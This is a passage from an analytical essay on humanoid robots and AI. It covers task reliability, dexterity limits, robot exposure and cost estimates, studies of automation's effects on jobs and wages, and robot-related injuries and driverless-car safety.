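mistakes a day. In a warehouse a hundred dropped packets might be tolerable, if somebody is there to pick them up. A hundred mistakes a day with medicines would not be.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose that making a bed takes 20 steps, that each succeeds with probability 0.99, and that one failure ruins the job. The robot then makes the bed successfully with probability

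0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so it fails almost one time in five. To succeed with 99 beds in a hundred, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent on every step, or one failure in 2,000. A short demonstration can therefore look nearly perfect while the same robot is useless for a morning's housework.

This calculation assumes that the robot can't retry a failed step. If it detects every failure and can try again once, with the same 99 per cent chance of success, each step fails only one time in 10,000 and the whole task succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time. So a robot that reliably detects its mistakes could be much more useful than one that makes slightly fewer. Retrying only helps when the mistake can be undone, so it would fix a pillowcase that has slipped off but not a broken cup.

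Robots in real workplaces are still much less reliable than long unsupervised tasks require. Agility reports that Digit moved about 25,000 totes at sites of the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98 per cent accuracy. If that is the share of totes moved correctly, about 500 went wrong. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 parts a day would fail with 20 of them. A car factory can put a worker nearby to deal with these failures, but the worker's wages add to the cost of using the robot.

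Parts also wear out. According to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian tabloid's summary of reporting by The Economist, Reflex Robotics wants its robots' joints to survive 20 million bends. A joint that bent 10,000 times a day would reach that limit in about five and a half years. Twenty million bends is a target, so today's joints presumably wear out sooner.

### Will today's humanoids learn to use their hands?

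Brooks thinks the companies now training humanoids are collecting the wrong data. People handle things largely by touch, which is why it is hard to button a shirt with numb fingers. Video records no touch, and teleoperation captures very little, because the robots' hands have few sensors and the operators can barely feel what the robot is holding. Brooks thinks no amount of such data will teach dexterity, and he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to directly replace manual workers within decades.

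Brooks expects the objection that learning from huge amounts of data has beaten careful engineering before, in speech recognition, image labelling and text generation. He replies that engineers in those fields first put the data into a form that suited human perception. Speech recognisers, for example, learned from sound that engineers had already split into short frames and frequency bands, using telephone-industry methods that kept whatever a listener needs to understand a voice. He thinks nobody has done the equivalent for touch.

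The history of robot hands supports his view. The parallel-jaw gripper, whose two fingers open and close like pliers, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. Brooks reports that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Holson has proposed testing humanoids on fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off their own hands.

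Robots can fold towels because the job avoids these weaknesses. Holson explains that a pinching grip is enough, a camera can see whether the grip has worked, and an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. His explanation also suggests a way to test Brooks's argument. If a skilled operator can do a task through the robot without feeling anything, recordings of the operator contain enough information to teach the robot that task. More recordings won't help with tasks the operator can't do. Companies could publish which household and factory tasks operators can and can't do this way, which would be more useful evidence than videos of robots dancing.

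Brooks's argument is strong against today's humanoids and training methods, but it doesn't show that dexterity is decades away. Companies can put better sensors in robot hands, and they have plenty of money to do it. A lot of paid work, such as driving and moving crates, also needs little dexterity. Brooks expects there to be many humanoids in fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models.

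The Economist is more optimistic. *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026), a briefing from November, suggests that humanoids' first destination may be the home. A household robot's mistakes don't stop a production line, and a family may not mind if it works slowly, although homes are more cluttered than factories and may have stairs, children and pets. However, according to Life.ru's summary of the magazine's reporting, humanoids are too expensive and not durable enough to replace workers on a large scale.

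Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, as saying that he now expects robots in daily life in five to ten years. He says his estimate two years ago would have been perhaps ten years, and three years ago he would probably not have expected them in his lifetime. Five to ten years from now is roughly 2031 to 2036, which falls entirely within the near term, so if Tan is right, the moderate claim has to hold in a world that already has general-purpose robots.

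Tan builds these systems, so he knows their abilities better than most people do, but he also has reason to be enthusiastic. His estimate resembles many earlier ones. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected predictions going back decades and found that they nearly always put household robots about ten years away. A Wall Street analyst said so in 1983, and in 2005 a South Korean minister promised a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Tan's estimate is more credible than theirs because a single model can now follow instructions in places where it wasn't trained. The part of his estimate with the least evidence is that robots will have reliable hands.

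### What the robot exposure index measures

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) tries to assess both what robots could do in the American economy and whether employers should buy them. It counts driverless cars and single-purpose factory arms as robots. Its index measures exposure, meaning the share of a job's tasks that a machine could perform, whether or not the machine is cheaper than a worker.

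The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, describes the method. The researchers examined about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations, and weighted each one by the time that workers spend on it and the number of people in the occupation. They also distinguished the surroundings in which a present-day robot could do the task, which gives four levels:

- No robot can do the task, even in highly controlled surroundings. Much of nursing and general repair work is at this level.
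- A robot can do it only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line.
- A robot can do it in a fairly orderly workplace, such as a warehouse.
- A robot can do it in unpredictable surroundings, such as public roads.

Physical tasks take up 46 per cent of all working hours, and robots can do 74 per cent of that work at one of the three higher levels. Multiplying the two gives

0.46 × 0.74 ≈ 0.34,

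so robots can do tasks that make up about 34 per cent of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do much of the work that robots can't. Anthropic estimates that about 80 per cent of working time is exposed to one or the other. Drivers and warehouse workers are among the people most exposed to robots, and exposed workers are more likely than others to be men, to have less education and to earn less.

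The index counts a task if any robot can do it, so a driverless taxi can count for driving and a welding arm for welding. Special-purpose robots alone could bring the score to 100 per cent, so the figure of 74 per cent does not show that general-purpose robots have nearly arrived. Brooks's pessimism about hands and Anthropic's high figure can therefore both be right.

According to the index, robots are competitive with people on cost for just 0.3 per cent of tasks. Packing is one of the few occupations where they are competitive, and 최 reports that robots can do 97 per cent of its tasks. Welding is an example of why robots are rarely competitive elsewhere. A robot with a camera can make the weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

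Anthropic finds that each year robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, the 26 per cent of physical work now beyond them would shrink only to about 21 per cent in ten years. This trend predates general-purpose AI models that can control robots, so it may understate future progress.

The index covers only paid jobs. If The Economist is right that robots will come to homes first, millions of them could be doing unpaid housework with little effect on the index. People aren't paid to do their own washing-up, so a household might buy a robot that wouldn't make sense for an employer.

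### When does a robot cost less than a worker?

An employer can compare a robot with a worker by calculating what the robot charges, in effect, for the work that a person does in an hour:

cost per worker-hour = (P ÷ L + M) ÷ (H × s)

Here P is the price of the robot, including installation, and L is its lifespan in years. M is the yearly cost of maintenance, electricity, software and human supervision. H is the number of hours the robot works per year, and s is its useful output relative to a person's, so s is 0.5 for a robot that gets half as much done. The robot breaks even when the result equals the full hourly cost of the worker, including wages, taxes and benefits.

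Digit offers a real price to put into the formula. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, reports that early customers will pay $100,000 a year for each robot under three-year contracts. If that fee covers everything, it replaces P ÷ L + M, and the cost of an hour's work depends on how long and how fast Digit works:

| Hours worked in a year | Cost at a worker's pace | Cost at half a worker's pace |
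|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $50 | $100 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $25 | $50 |
| 7,000 (most of the day and night) | $14 | $29 |

An employer whose workers cost $25 an hour would break even on a Digit only if it matched their pace for two full shifts a day. Charging need not prevent this, because the new model works for 90 minutes after a nine-minute charge. But a warehouse that opens for only one shift gains nothing from the robot's ability to work longer, and any employee who has to supervise it adds to the cost.

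Black points out that the yearly fee is less than the $125,000 Agility spent on materials for each previous-generation robot, which he calls a mismatch. The gap is less alarming because a customer pays $300,000 over the three years, but that money also has to cover assembly, repairs, software and research, and Agility is still losing money.

Other humanoids are much cheaper. Sellers cites an average price of about $29,600 for those shipped in the first half of 2026. Black reports that the consultancy McKinsey thinks humanoids must cost $20,000 to $50,000 to compete with human labour, so the average is already in that range. But most of the robots shipped went to laboratories and exhibitions. A robot that does little useful work has an s close to zero, and dividing by s makes each hour of work extremely expensive even if the robot itself costs little.

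The formula also explains why estimates differ so widely. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) gives two figures in its title, and reasonable-looking assumptions can produce either. A $29,600 robot that works at a person's pace for 5,000 hours a year, lasts three years and never needs repair costs about $2 an hour. Digit, at $100,000 a year, costs about $35 an hour if it works two shifts at 70 per cent of a person's pace. Employers will want to know s before they believe the lower figure, and manufacturers seldom publish it.

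### Forty years or six?

Anthropic estimates that robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10 per cent of tasks if their prices follow past trends. According to 최, this means a fall of about 3 per cent a year. After 40 years, prices would then be

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

of what they are now, a fall of about 70 per cent. So the forecast implies that robots have to become about 70 per cent cheaper to compete for a tenth of tasks. The 40 years come entirely from the assumed rate. If prices fell by 20 per cent a year, they would reach the same level in between five and six years, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 and 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. At 10 per cent a year it would take a little under twelve.

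The threshold for the moderate claim is a fall in robot costs of about 11.5 per cent a year, which would bring robots to 10 per cent of tasks within ten years. At the 3 per cent trend, robots would be only about 26 per cent cheaper by the end of 2036. Anthropic's analysis, as 최 reports it, puts the competitive share at 0.8 per cent of working hours after a 20 per cent price cut, so the share in 2036 would be only slightly higher. Society could absorb that much change from robots without much trouble. RethinkX expects a much faster fall, to under $1 an hour before 2035. From Digit's best case of $14 an hour, costs would have to fall by more than a quarter every year to reach that level.

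Humanoid robots will probably get cheaper faster than industrial arms have. The price of a new product often falls by a fairly constant percentage each time its makers double the total number ever built. For solar panels, the drop has been roughly 20 per cent. Factories have bought industrial arms for decades, whereas humanoids are only now entering mass production, so their total can double more quickly.

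Suppose humanoid prices fall 15 per cent each time the total ever built doubles, and shipments rise steadily from 60,000 in 2026 to IDC's forecast of 750,000 in 2030. The total would then double a little more than four times, and prices would halve in four years, a fall of about 16 per cent a year. That is fast enough to cross the dividing line, but it depends on buyers wanting 750,000 humanoids, and they won't unless the robots become much more useful.

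Employers also pay for more than the machine. Agility charges companies about $500,000 to try Digit in their own operations, according to Sellers, and cheaper motors do little to reduce the labour of fitting a robot into a workplace. In the welding example, a cheaper arm still can't climb the ladder. Greater ability could matter more than a lower price, since doubling a robot's useful output halves the cost of its work, as halving all its costs would. If general-purpose AI models give robots that ability, the 40-year forecast will be far too long even if the machines never become cheap.

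## How far would robots and AI disrupt work and income?

A machine that is cheaper than a worker doesn't necessarily reduce the number of jobs. American banks employed more tellers in 2010 than in 1980, even though they had installed around 400,000 cash machines, because the machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more branches. Teller numbers later fell as customers moved to banking on their phones. How much robots disrupt work depends on whether automation creates as many jobs as it removes.

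### How automation removes and creates work

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A machine displaces workers when it takes over some of their tasks at a lower cost. The machine also makes the product cheaper, so people buy more of it and the remaining human tasks need more workers. Over time businesses also invent new tasks, which bring workers back as long as people do them better or more cheaply than machines.

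Suppose a furniture factory makes 100 wardrobes a day, each wardrobe requires ten tasks, and each task takes one worker a whole day. The factory then needs

10 × 100 = 1,000 workers.

Robots take over three of the tasks, which leaves 700 jobs. Wardrobes become cheaper and sales rise to 120 a day, so employment recovers to 840. The factory then offers wardrobes fitted to the customer's bedroom, and people measure the rooms and design the wardrobes. People now do nine tasks per wardrobe, so the factory employs 1,080, more than before the robots arrived. But if robots can also do the measuring and design, employment stays at 840.

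| Stage | Human tasks per wardrobe | Wardrobes a day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Robots take three tasks | 7 | 100 | 700 |
| Lower prices raise sales | 7 | 120 | 840 |
| People do two new tasks | 9 | 120 | 1,080 |
| Robots do the new tasks instead | 7 | 120 | 840 |

Without new tasks for people, sales would have to rise 43 per cent above their original level to restore all 1,000 jobs. If people had only one task left, the factory would need to sell ten times as many wardrobes as it did at the start, and if they had none, no increase in sales would bring back any jobs.

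Other parts of the economy may employ workers displaced from a factory. People who save money on wardrobes, for example, may spend it in restaurants and so create jobs there, provided that machines don't do that work too.

In recent decades, machines in the United States have taken over workers' tasks faster than new tasks have appeared. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks appeared roughly as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987. Between 1987 and 2017, new tasks appeared only about half as fast as machines took over old ones.

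### What factory robots did to jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo also produced the best-known evidence that robots reduce employment. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they compared 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They expected robots to affect an area more if many of its people had worked in industries where robots later spread quickly, such as car-making. They measured that spread in European countries to avoid mistaking a slump in American industry for an effect of robots.

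"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with less affected areas. The estimated losses for the country as a whole were smaller, at 0.2 percentage points (about 3.3 jobs per robot) and 0.42 per cent, because some of the benefit of cheaper goods goes to people in other areas.

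In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or about 5 per cent to output per hour over the whole period. They found no significant fall in total employment, although the share of work done by low-skilled people shrank.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied German local labour markets from 1994 to 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). Robots reduced employment in manufacturing, but new jobs in services fully offset the loss. Manufacturers mostly kept the workers they had, often by giving them new tasks, and hired fewer young people. Young people responded by choosing university over vocational training.

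These results differ partly because the researchers made different comparisons. If a car plant cuts its workforce and a nearby café loses customers as a result, a comparison of areas counts the loss at the café, while a comparison of industries may miss it. Germany's unions and works councils also make dismissals harder than in the United States, and Germany exports many cars and industrial robots, so more of the extra demand created jobs at home. Nobody has established how much each of these differences matters.

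All three studies cover robots that mostly do one job in one place, so their findings may not fully apply to general-purpose robots. The German recovery depended on service jobs. A displaced welder who takes a job in a hotel or care home won't compete with welding robots there, but might compete with general-purpose robots.

The number of robots could also be far larger. American employers added only about one robot per thousand workers during the period that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied, while a million humanoids in the United States would be about six per thousand. If their national estimate still applied, the share of people in work would fall by about 1.2 percentage points, roughly as much as in a mild recession. The estimate may well not apply, because today's humanoids do less useful work than an industrial arm, whereas a humanoid that could do almost any job would displace people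 in many more industries.

### Young workers and AI

AI software already does tasks in many occupations, so its effects on employment may be a better guide to those of a general-purpose technology than the effects of welding arms. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analysed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. The paper divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do, and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

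They found no widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

so employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Employers had mainly hired fewer of them, not dismissed more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

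Several findings suggest that AI is a cause. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with tasks they still do themselves. The gap kept growing after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

Other findings suggest that AI is only part of the explanation. Employment in the most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had begun to fall relative to other occupations before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that this relative employment has fallen by about 30 percentage points among young workers since 2020, and that 13 of those points merely reversed the boom. When they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from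 18 points to 9. They aren't sure this adjustment is right, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach. A large government survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and the true gap could be zero.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment. If AI were causing mass redundancies, employment at those firms should be falling faster than at others.

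The French data also make it harder to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that jobs that are easier to do from home are also easier to automate. Employers might be avoiding beginners in these jobs because they are hard to train remotely, rather than because AI can do the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that remote work explained little of the American gap, but they acknowledge that researchers using online professional profiles found it explained much more.

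The evidence for blaming AI is weakest in Canada. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. That doesn't rule out a small effect. In an earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, the agency's economists Mehdi and Frenette found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. They list the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States as other possible influences on recent trends.

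These studies can't establish cause, because none of them assigned AI to occupations at random. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't has a similar weakness, since firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt it. AI probably accounts for some of the fall in hiring of young Americans, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Even if AI accounts for the whole fall, the effect on society as a whole is small so far. Many young people have found work less exposed to AI, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American payroll sample is only about 2 per cent lower than in late 2022. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, sees no significant effect on the American labour market yet. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June.

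### Three scenarios for 2030

Low unemployment today is compatible with very different futures. Korinek and colleagues, including McCrory and other economists at Anthropic, built a model of the American economy to compare them. They divide workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, such as managers, programmers and office staff, make up about 62 per cent of the total. The other group is everyone else, such as builders and cleaners. In the model, AI takes over or assists with knowledge work only. Displaced knowledge workers look for jobs in both groups, but moving to the other group takes time, so unemployment rises while they search.

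The researchers' scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how easily displaced workers find new jobs. The researchers don't assign probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
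| Pay of knowledge workers, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay of other workers, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment overall | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the modest and substantial scenarios, unemployment stays well within its historical range. In the extreme scenario, the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers suffer badly, and overall unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent. That is higher than the peak of just under 10 per cent that followed the 2008 financial crisis, but about half the American rate at the worst of the Great Depression. Unemployment at that level would by itself be severe disruption rather than catastrophe, since the country recovered from worse.

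The extreme scenario also makes the country much richer without raising workers' total income. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to about 45 per cent while output rises by about 32 per cent, and

0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60,

so they receive almost exactly what they would have received without AI. The entire gain goes to the owners of capital, such as data centres and company shares. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of national output, roughly as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore knowledge workers' lost income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 per cent ahead.

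Compensating workers could be harder with less capable AI, because a machine only slightly better than the person it replaces can eliminate a job while creating little wealth to share. In one variation, AI spreads and improves only as fast as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as aggressively as in the extreme scenario, and investors are slow to build new capital. Output rises by 7 per cent, but total labour income falls, and compensating knowledge workers would take 84 per cent of the gains.

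Anthropic sells AI systems, so it has an interest in how people see their effects, but its *What will our economic future look like?* includes economists' objections alongside the results. Some reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects that are already visible. The model also leaves out the drop in spending by people who lose their jobs, which can put others out of work.

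The model's most important omission here is robots. In the extreme scenario, pay outside knowledge work rises by a third because AI can't do that work and the growing economy needs more of it. Capable, cheap robots would compete for those jobs. The model stops at 2030 largely to avoid assuming that physical work would stay out of reach for longer.

Most of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anton Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities and use are growing. When the researchers ran the model with the expectations American adults gave in a survey, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario.

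### Wages when machines can do nearly everything

According to economic theory, when machines can do almost all of a job, wages may rise steeply for the people who do the rest. Suppose machines can do 99 of the 100 tasks in building a house, and only people can do the wiring. As the other 99 tasks become cheaper, builders want to put up more houses, but they can't finish any of them without electricians, who can therefore charge more.

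Their position changes completely when a machine learns to do wiring. No employer who cares only about the result will then pay a person more than the machine charges for the same work, so

highest wage = cost of a robot-hour × (person's output per hour ÷ robot's output per hour).

If robot labour cost $1 an hour, as RethinkX expects before 2035, an electrician who worked at a robot's pace could earn at most $1 an hour, and one who worked twice as fast could earn at most $2. Wages might therefore rise for years and then collapse, so rising pay wouldn't prove that workers were safe.

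Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled this possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They showed that wages can keep rising indefinitely if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but collapse if machines eventually master every task. Wages can also fall before then if automation frees workers faster than businesses can build the machines and workplaces those workers need to be productive.

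A common reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him because her time is worth more in court. Likewise, people would do the work where machines had the smallest advantage. The reply is correct as long as machines are scarce. If businesses can build another robot whenever they have a use for one, a robot's time isn't scarce like the lawyer's, and comparative advantage guarantees only that people could find work at some wage, which might be too low to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries became cheap, but the work often wasn't worth the cost of feeding and stabling them.

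Two things could limit the harm to workers. Cheap robots would make many goods cheaper, so a low wage would buy more than it does now, though land in popular cities would stay scarce. Some customers will also pay to have a person do the work, as they do with live musicians and probably would with priests or therapists. Such jobs seem unlikely to employ most of the population, but people with much more money and free time might want more of these services than anyone now expects.

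In its June 2026 economic policy framework, Anthropic accepts that AI may become a general substitute for human labour, and notes that economists' models include futures in which output doubles but wages collapse. Wages would collapse this way only if machines could do both physical and knowledge work. Robots' poor dexterity and high cost therefore protect wages for now, even for office workers, who could still move into physical jobs.

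### Who receives the benefits?

Besides raising output, robots can take over work that injures people. Rania Gihleb and colleagues found in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022) that American areas where robots spread more had fewer workplace injuries. For a typical difference in robot use between areas, there were about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per hundred workers. But the same areas also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems. In Germany, they found that robots made jobs less physically demanding, with no significant effect on mental health. This contrast fits the employment studies, since German workers were more likely than Americans to keep a job that had become safer.

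Ageing countries need more carers than they can find. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston and colleagues studied Japanese nursing homes, using differences in regional subsidies to separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes that buy them and homes that don't. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and found it easier to keep staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which the researchers think may reflect a lighter workload. These robots mostly helped staff with tasks such as lifting and monitoring residents, so the study offers little evidence about robots that could do a carer's whole job.

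When automation cuts costs, customers benefit if competition forces prices down, but owners keep more of the gains if a few companies control the best machines. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold around nine-tenths of the shares that households own, so without new taxes or wider ownership, most of the profit would go to people who are already rich. Retired workers with pension funds would receive some of it, but young people who had never found a first job would receive very little.

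The losses will also fall on different people in different places. In the robot exposure index, the most exposed American workers are disproportionately men with less education. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge how automation of all kinds could affect nearly 19,000 tasks in 124 countries. It found that women are more concentrated than men in occupations such as clerical work, where machines would replace workers instead of helping them.

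### When would job loss become a catastrophe?

Losing a job can be disastrous for the person who loses it, but societies have coped with many millions of job losses. They could fail to cope if the losses came too quickly, if they affected nearly every kind of work, or if people who could no longer earn a living had no other income.

A rough formula shows why speed matters:

extra unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced each year × years they take to find a new job.

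If machines displace 1 per cent of workers a year and each finds a new job in three months, unemployment rises by a quarter of a percentage point. If they displace 10 per cent a year and the search takes eight months, unemployment rises by nearly 7 points. The typical respondent to the survey expected someone displaced by AI to search for about that long. If the search takes two years instead, unemployment rises by 20 points. Faster displacement also tends to lengthen the search, because more people compete for the same vacancies.

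Farming is the classic example of a society absorbing a huge loss of jobs. It employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 per cent in 2000, a fall of roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. Many farmers retired and their children took other work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, knowledge work loses jobs equal to about 13 per cent of all employment in three and a half years, nearly ten times as fast. At that speed, retirements could absorb only a small share of the losses.

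The breadth of automation matters because every past recovery relied on work that machines couldn't do. Farm workers moved to factories, and displaced factory workers moved to services. If AI takes over office work in the next few years while robots remain clumsy and expensive, office workers can still retrain as electricians or carers, though the change would be painful. If robots become capable and cheap at the same time, displaced workers could turn to neither office work nor manual work. The two shocks would probably be far apart in time if robot prices kept falling at their slow past rate, but much closer if RethinkX's forecast proved right.

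Even so, a society in which almost nobody had a job needn't be a catastrophe. Robots would still grow food and build houses, and the remaining problem would be giving people a claim on what the robots produced. Governments already do this for pensioners and children. But rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mainly on wages, so their revenue would shrink just as more people needed help. Governments could tax profits, land or robots instead, if the owners didn't prevent it and people whose labour nobody needed still had enough political influence to demand it.

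The economist Amartya Sen showed that losing an income can kill people even when there is food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he argued that a food shortage was not the main cause of the Bengal famine of 1943, in which some three million people died. By his estimate, the food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. Rice prices had risen far beyond the wages of farm labourers, fishermen and other rural workers, and the colonial government failed to bring them relief in time. Some historians think the shortage was worse than Sen believed, but they don't dispute that most of the people who died could no longer afford to eat.

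A wealthy democracy with a working welfare system is very unlikely to let that happen within ten years. The danger is greater in countries that depend on selling cheap labour abroad. Clothing makes up more than four-fifths of Bangladesh's exports, and the industry employs about four million people. If robots in Ohio could sew shirts for less, those jobs could disappear even if Bangladesh itself used no robots, and the Bangladeshi government would have no way to tax the robots' owners to support the workers who lost them.

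## How much physical harm can robots do through accident, attack and war?

Robots can also kill people directly, even without goals of their own. The first recorded American death came in 1979, when a robot arm that fetched parts struck a worker at a car plant. The arm kept working, and nobody found the victim for another 30 minutes. An accident like this usually kills one person, but someone who deliberately used thousands of robots to attack people could kill far more.

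### Deaths and injuries at work

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths involving robots in official records of fatal injuries over 26 years. That is about 1.6 a year, compared with about 5,000 deaths a year from all work injuries in the country. In 83 per cent of the cases the robot was fixed in place, and in more than half somebody was maintaining it, for example by clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Layne searched the records by keyword, so the count may have missed deaths described in other terms.

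The death toll stayed steady while robots became much more common. Layne found nine deaths between 1998 and 2002 and nine between 2013 and 2017. Over roughly the whole period, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000.

Most robot-related injuries at work are minor. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. In 85 per cent of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Six workers could never work again and one died. A fifth of the claims were for strains and similar injuries, which workers can get from lifting parts near a robot, even if it never touches them. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may be one reason.

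These figures come mainly from robots that stay in one place, often behind a fence, and mobile robots cause different injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 severe robot accidents in the United States between 2015 and 2022, 23 of them caused by mobile robots. It found that fixed robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

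As a rough estimate, if the United States had a hundred million household robots and they killed people at the same rate as industrial robots, they would kill about 700 Americans a year. The country had about a quarter of a million industrial robots in 2017, and they had been killing just under two people a year, or one for every 140,000 robots. The rate could be higher in homes, which have children and no safety fences. But even at ten times the rate, household robots would kill about 7,000 people a year, compared with about 40,000 killed on American roads. Robot deaths on that scale would be a serious public health problem, and one that governments know how to regulate.

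### Are driverless cars safer than people?

Driverless cars are the best-studied robots that work among the public. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. The study covered about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers in the same places, and 81 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury. The study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often.

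TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* points out that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo's advantage over attentive, sober drivers would be smaller. But drunk and tired drivers are on the road, so the average is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries driverless cars would prevent.

Waymo has published figures for a much longer distance, 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance, while its own cars had three. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare. American traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths, and chance could easily explain a difference of one or two.

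The results don't show that driverless cars in general are safe. Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. But if their records are similar, replacing human drivers would prevent far more deaths than industrial robots have caused.

### Why a falling humanoid is dangerous

Brooks argues that today's full-size humanoids are unsafe to stand near because they can fall. A driverless car that detects a fault can usually stop, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. These robots balance with powerful motors, which put a lot of energy into the legs when the robot starts to tip. The legs get rid of the extra energy by pushing against the ground if the robot recovers, but if it falls, its heavy metal legs can swing freely and hit anyone nearby.

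Many people have stood next to a half-size humanoid and felt safe. Brooks warns them not to assume that a full-size one will be nearly as safe. If a designer multiplies every length by s, the robot's mass rises by s³, and he calculates that the energy needed to move it in the same way rises by as much. For a robot 50 per cent bigger,

1.5³ ≈ 3.4,

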